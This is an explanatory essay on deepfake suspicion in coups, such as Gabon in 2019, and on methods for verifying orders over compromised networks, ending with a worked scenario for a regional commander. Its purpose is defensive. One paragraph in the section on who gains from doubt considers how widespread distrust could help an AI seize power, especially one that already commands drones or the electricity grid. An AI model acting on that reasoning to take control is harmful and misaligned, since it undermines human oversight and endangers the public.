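President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia. His government said little about his condition, and rumours spread that he was dead or incapacitated. At New Year the government released a video address he had recorded in Morocco, where he was recovering. His face looked stiff and he hardly blinked, and some opponents said the video was a deepfake.

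On 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers led by Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang seized the state radio station in Libreville and called on people to rise up. Loyal forces retook the station within hours, killed two of the plotters and arrested Ondo Obiang. Forensic examinations later found no sign that anyone had faked the video, and a stroke could explain Bongo's appearance in it.

There is only weak evidence that suspicion of a deepfake caused the coup attempt in Gabon, though people often cite it as an example. Ondo Obiang said on the radio that President Bongo's recorded address had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. A soldier could reach that conclusion from a genuine video of a sick man. The government's secrecy had already created the doubt, and one short recording made abroad could not remove it. Bongo could have answered the rumours better by meeting people in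 Libreville, but he wasn't well enough.

In August 2023 other soldiers did overthrow Ali Bongo. In a video from house arrest, he asked friends around the world to "make noise". Few people seriously disputed that it was him, but the video did not return him to power.

### Who gains from doubt?

Nobody has measured the effect of widespread suspicion of AI fakes on a government's chances of surviving a crisis. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) finds that researchers have no definitive account of how even older methods, such as censorship and propaganda, affect stability in the long term. The 2019 coup attempt in Gabon doesn't show which of the two views is right, because Bongo's side both held office and had more troops in the capital.

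Widespread doubt arguably favours the incumbent. Most officers are obeying the government before a crisis, and an officer who stops trusting all new evidence keeps his old estimate of who will win and goes on obeying. Doubt also weakens defection cascades. A commander who would change sides after four colleagues had done so, but who believes only half the reports he hears, has to hear of about eight.

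This argument applies best to an uprising, in which the challenger needs many people to do something new and dangerous. It is much weaker for a coup whose plotters already hold the capital, because the government then has to persuade people to act, and an officer who doubts every message will also doubt the president's appeal for help.

Physical force counts for more when nobody believes messages, but the larger force doesn't necessarily benefit. An army of ten battalions spread over a country depends on orders and reports that its officers may no longer trust, while a single company can coordinate by shouting. Lieutenant Arthur, whose 120 men were defeated in Accra in 1967, might have had time to recruit more support if the opposing officers had needed a day to convince one another that their messages were genuine.

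General doubt therefore seems to favour whichever side can win with people who are already together and know one another. Early in a crisis that may be the presidential guard, and a few hours later it may be the mutineers who have surrounded it. Whether doubt helps an AI depends on what the AI controls. If it can only send messages, it needs strangers to act on them, and suspicious officials will be harder to recruit, though easy to keep from acting. If it already commands drones or runs the electricity grid, its opponents' inability to believe one another could help it more than any particular lie.

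## How can an official check a report on a compromised network?

An official who doubts a message can check it through a separate channel, which is called out-of-band verification. It works however realistic the fake is. An officer who gets a call from a voice clone that sounds exactly like a general can contact the general another way and ask whether he called.

In a crisis, officials should assume that someone has already broken into their network. Hackers using AI have attacked organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement bodies, since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). CISA (2024), the American cybersecurity agency, told senior officials to assume that outsiders could intercept or manipulate anything they sent from a mobile device.

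### What makes a second channel independent?

A second channel is independent if a forger who has corrupted the first would have to do separate work to corrupt the second. An independent channel usually requires different equipment, a different operator, and contact details the official wrote down before the crisis.

Two apps on the same phone don't count as separate channels if the phone is compromised. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a US government standard for logging in to computer systems, accepts two channels that end on the same device only if the device doesn't leak information from one to the other. A phone with spyware on it fails this condition. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns of Spyware Targeting Messaging App Users* describes attackers who get into a messaging app and then use it to compromise the rest of the phone. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Threat actors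 targeting messaging applications* (2025) reports that some attacks on officials and soldiers work without the owner clicking or doing anything else, so he may have no reason to suspect anything.

Separate phones can still depend on one telephone company. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a forger controls the telephone exchange and can answer every call an official makes. If the forger doesn't control it, each call has a 20% chance of misleading the official for some other reason, such as a stolen phone.

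| Checks, all of which agree | Chance that they are all misleading |
|---|---|
| One call | 28% |
| Three calls to different people | 11% |
| Ten calls to different people | 10% |
| One call, and a captain sent by car who has a 20% chance of being misled | 6% |

One call and one captain are therefore better than ten calls.

### Calling back

The simplest check is to hang up and dial a number the official already has. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) warns that criminals can make a call appear to come from a real government number, and tells people not to use contact details the caller gives them. Calling back defeats this trick because a forger who fakes the number on the official's screen still doesn't receive calls to it. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, also recommends using only contact details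 the recipient stored and confirmed beforehand.

A forger may try to choose the second channel. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes impostors who sent a text message and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, by the NSA, FBI and CISA, describes a 2023 case in which a forger imitated an executive on a poor-quality WhatsApp call and then in a Teams video meeting. He blamed the bad connection, suggested switching to text, and asked for money. The forger had arranged all three channels through which the employee heard from the supposed executive.

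Calling back fails if the forger controls the line or has transferred the number to another phone. NIST advises organisations to look for a recent SIM change or number transfer before relying on a telephone. It doesn't allow email for out-of-band checks.

Some of the official advice is less useful in a coup. The FBI suggests listening closely to tone and word choice, but admits that a clone can sound nearly identical. It also tells people who are unsure to contact their security officials, who may be among the plotters.

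### The Ferrari call

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to be from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but came from an unfamiliar number. They mentioned a large acquisition and asked for "utmost discretion". *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode, reports that a caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using a different phone because the deal was confidential, and that it would require a currency transaction.

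The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation and said he needed to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

The question was good because it concerned something recent and trivial that no public source would mention. It would have failed if Vigna had recommended the book in a message and the forger had read it. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (June 2026) warned that Russian spies were tricking officials and soldiers into giving up the keys to their message backups. A spy with a key can read years of private and group conversations, and an AI could search them for an answer during the call. An official should therefore ask about something that the two of them never put in writing.

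He can also ask about something that never happened, such as a fishing trip. Someone with only stolen messages might find no mention of the trip, but couldn't be sure it hadn't happened.

Neither question would have revealed that the real Vigna was speaking under duress. The Ferrari executive already had reason to be suspicious because the number and the request were strange. He could also have caught the impostor by calling Vigna's usual phone.

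### Agreed words and codes on paper

The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word to identify one another, and officers can do the same. They should use the word only once if anyone might be listening. They can also agree on another word that means "someone is forcing me to say this", which helps as long as the captors don't know about it.

A forger with live voice clones could place itself between a colonel and a minister, speaking to each in the other's voice. If the colonel asked a question to verify the minister's identity, the forger would pass it to the real minister, relay the correct answer, and then add a false order. The colonel and the minister can guard against this by agreeing on a different code word for each action. A forger who obtained the minister's word for "stay where you are" could not then use it to make the colonel arrest a governor.

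Single-use codes printed on paper are a more formal version of the same idea, and armies use something similar to authenticate orders. NIST requires such codes to be random and at least six digits long, so a forger has at most a one-in-a-million chance per guess. A hacker can't steal the printed sheet through a computer, but a clerk with access to it could photograph it.

NIST has also stopped accepting systems that show a person two codes and ask whether they match, because people approve the request without comparing the codes. A colonel should therefore ask the caller to read out the code, rather than read it out himself and ask the caller to confirm it.

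Software could eventually do some of this automatically. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that hides a faint signal in the sound of a call. The signal proves that the caller's device holds a secret it shared earlier with the recipient's device, and checking it doesn't require the internet. The system would stop a stranger with a voice clone, but not someone who had stolen the phone or was threatening its owner.

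### Sending people

A courier can carry a signed note and bring back an answer without using the network, but the note may be out of date when he arrives, and an enemy can follow him. Osama bin Laden avoided telephones and the internet for years, and American intelligence found him by tracking his courier.

Meeting a colleague in person protects an official against every kind of synthetic media, but it doesn't show that the colleague is telling the truth, as Major Remer found in Berlin in 1944.

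An official who sends someone to look at a place should ask for details that can be compared with other accounts, such as which gate is open and what badges the guards are wearing. Two scouts who travel by different roads and report separately are better than two who share a car, because those who travel together will talk and may settle on one story.

An official can also require several people to agree before anyone acts, provided they learned the fact separately. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* recommends that two people each verify a large payment through their own channels, because deceiving both at once takes more work. AI reduces that extra work, so an employee who hears from a director and then from the company's lawyer may have heard from the same forger both times. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with using AI to impersonate both executives and lawyers and steal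 about $129 million, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*.

| Check | Time needed | What it defeats | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back a known number | Minutes | A false caller ID or a newly created account | A forger who controls the line, or a colleague acting under threat |
| Agreed word | Seconds | A voice clone | Someone who overheard the word, or a traitor who knows it |
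| Question about private history | Under a minute | A forger without the pair's records | Stolen messages, coercion, or a friend who talked |
| Single-use code on paper | A minute or two | A forger who has only broken into computers | A copied sheet, or a traitor who holds one |
| Courier | Travel time, twice if he needs a reply | An intruder on the network | Capture, bribery, and changes during the journey |
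| Meeting in person | Travel time | Synthetic voices and faces | Lies, and threats to a colleague's family |
| Sending someone to look | Travel time both ways | Fabricated videos and reports | A staged scene, or a dishonest scout |
| Several people who learned separately | As long as the slowest of them takes | One person's mistake or treachery | A source or telephone exchange that they all share |

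### Do people follow these routines under pressure?

The closest evidence comes from encrypted messaging and calling apps, many of which let two people compare a short code to check that nobody is intercepting their conversation. *Sounds Good?* (2024) cites several studies showing that people almost never compare these codes, and *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022) cites an experiment in which only 13% of users completed the check successfully.

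People who do compare codes often do it badly. *Stress Testing Social Media Authentication Ceremonies of End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2026) summarises work by Shirvanian and Saxena in which attackers succeeded 30 to 40% of the time because people compared codes hastily during internet calls. It also describes a later experiment in which people comparing codes remotely made systematic mistakes when short of time. *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017) appears to report that experiment, and attributes much of the difficulty to having to compare codes across two apps.

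Officers may do better than these participants, because they practise procedures and know how serious a mistake could be. But they would also be more frightened and tired. The NSA, FBI and CISA recommend rehearsing the response to a deepfake with the executives forgers are most likely to target. A ministry could do this by occasionally sending its own officers a false order and recording how many call back to check it. The drill would need careful limits, since an officer might obey the order, or later dismiss a real one as another drill.

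Fraud researchers also suggest watching how a caller behaves. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) treats urgency, demands for secrecy and attempts to avoid verification as warning signs, and counts a claim as unverified if the speaker refuses a check. Urgency and secrecy are much weaker signs in a coup, because a real minister trying to save his government would also be hurried and secretive. Refusing to give a code is more suspicious, because a real minister could read it out in seconds unless he had fled without it.

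### When checking is difficult or dangerous

War can make several checks fail at once. The phone number of the Iranian riot police officer interviewed in Liberties changed six times in under two months, so nobody could have relied on calling him back on a number written down earlier. His superiors changed too often for him and them to build up the shared memories needed for a private question. Commanders also kept moving house, so a courier might not have found them.

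Paper codes could have survived this if each superior had passed them to his successor, although a superior who disappears may take his codes with him. The officer feared retaliation from his own government, so the interviewer reached him through handwritten or printed notes delivered by hand. This was slow, but it still worked when the officer's phone number had changed again.

Asking colleagues what is happening can also look like plotting. A colonel who rings three others during a coup to find out which side they are on is doing what a plotter would do. Even a private channel set up in advance can become evidence against him. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, prosecutors treated use of the encrypted messaging app ByLock as evidence of belonging to the movement that the government blamed, and courts convicted thousands of people partly on that basis.

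The colonel can reduce this danger by asking about facts rather than loyalties. "Have you received an order to move?" is safer than "Are you with them?" He could also keep a witness in the room and a record of each call, although the other side might use the record against him if it won.

A check may also help an enemy. A phone call can reveal where the official is, and anyone listening can learn that he has doubts. A meeting puts valuable targets in one place. Israel found one such meeting in June 2025 through bodyguards' phones, so a general who leaves his own phone at home might still be located through his driver's. Plotters can also arrest everyone who comes to a meeting, so a loyal officer may be right to refuse even a genuine invitation.

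Delaying action to check a report also carries risk. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) proposes treating anything a person sees or hears as potentially fake until someone has verified it. An officer who applied this rule to every message would do nothing for hours, which may help the plotters.

These routines protect whoever uses them. They could stop a forger from turning the army against an elected government, but they could also help a repressive government keep its riot police obedient while real crowds call for its removal. An order to fire on protesters can be genuine and still unlawful, so an officer who confirms it still has to decide whether to obey.

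### A commander with two hours

Suppose a regional commander 300 kilometres from the capital receives a video, a message and then a call on his mobile phone at eight in the evening. The video shows rebels inside the presidential palace. The message, sent from another officer's account, says that two neighbouring brigade commanders have joined them. The caller, who sounds like the chief of the general staff, says that a new council has taken power and orders the commander to arrest the provincial governor and send a battalion to the capital by ten.

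Before the three items arrived, the commander gave the rebels a 20% chance. If the items are as strong as the three reports in the earlier example, they would together raise his estimate to 87% if independent. But all three came to one phone on one network, so he should count them as one report, which raises his estimate only to 43%. That falls between the earlier thresholds of a third and 80%, so he would neither defend the government nor join the rebels.

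The official should start the slowest useful check first, because it will take most of the time he has. He should then check the order he was given, because obeying it would mean doing things he can't undo. He could study the video for an hour and learn very little.

| Time | What he does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8:05 | Sends a captain by car to the nearer brigade commander, 40 kilometres away | The trip takes about 90 minutes, including time to talk |
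| 8:10 | Rings the general staff on the fixed military line, with a number and a code sheet from his safe | The line uses different equipment, and he chose the number |
| 8:20 | Calls the other brigade commander by radio and asks him a private question | The radio doesn't depend on the telephone exchange |
| 8:30 | Asks five of his staff to ring relatives in the capital and find out what they can see | A forger is unlikely to have prepared for these people |
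| 9:35 | Hears the captain's report | He still has 25 minutes to act |

The staff shouldn't tell their relatives what is in the video, or the relatives may repeat it as though they had seen it. The staff should also find out whether each relative is describing what they saw on the street or on television.

Meanwhile, the commander can recall soldiers from leave, fuel the vehicles, double the guard on the armoury and offer the governor a few guards. He should postpone arresting the governor, declaring for either side, firing on anyone or sending troops into the capital. The preparations carry some risk, because people outside the gate may film the engines starting and conclude that he has chosen a side.

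Suppose the captain finds the nearer brigade commander at his desk, still following the president's orders. The message was false, and since it may share a source with the video and the call, the commander should stop counting all three as evidence, which returns his estimate to 20%. If he thinks a neighbour is twice as likely to stay loyal when the government is winning as when it is losing, the captain's report lowers that estimate to about 11%. The commander should refuse the order and warn other units by radio.

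If the captain instead sees the neighbour with rebel officers and free to leave, the defection is real. Suppose such a defection is four times as likely when the rebels are winning. Starting again from 20%, the commander should raise the estimate of their chance of winning to 50%, which is still too low to justify joining them. A true report of one defection doesn't make the video or the order genuine, because a forger can mix real news with false.

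The hardest case is when the official learns nothing. The military line is dead, the radio is jammed, the relatives don't answer and the captain hasn't come back. Either side could have cut the lines, so the silence is weak evidence of who is winning, and his estimate stays near 43%.

Waiting may do more harm here than in the earlier arrest example, where delaying a valid order counted as a harm of only 10 and the officer waited if he saw more than a 10% chance that the order was false. If missing the ten o'clock deadline would count as a harm of 30, this commander should wait only if that chance is above 25%. An order from an unconfirmed voice on a network he has good reason to distrust is still more than 25% likely to be false, so he shouldn't arrest the governor.

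Whether to send the battalion is a closer decision, because he can send it part of the way. He could give its commander half of a torn card and a written order to wait at a bridge 100 kilometres short of the capital until an officer the commander knows arrives with the other half. If communications never return, the battalion stays at the bridge. But both sides will see it on the road and may claim that it is coming to help them. If he thinks those claims would do more harm than a late arrival, he should keep it in barracks, knowing that the government may fall without it.
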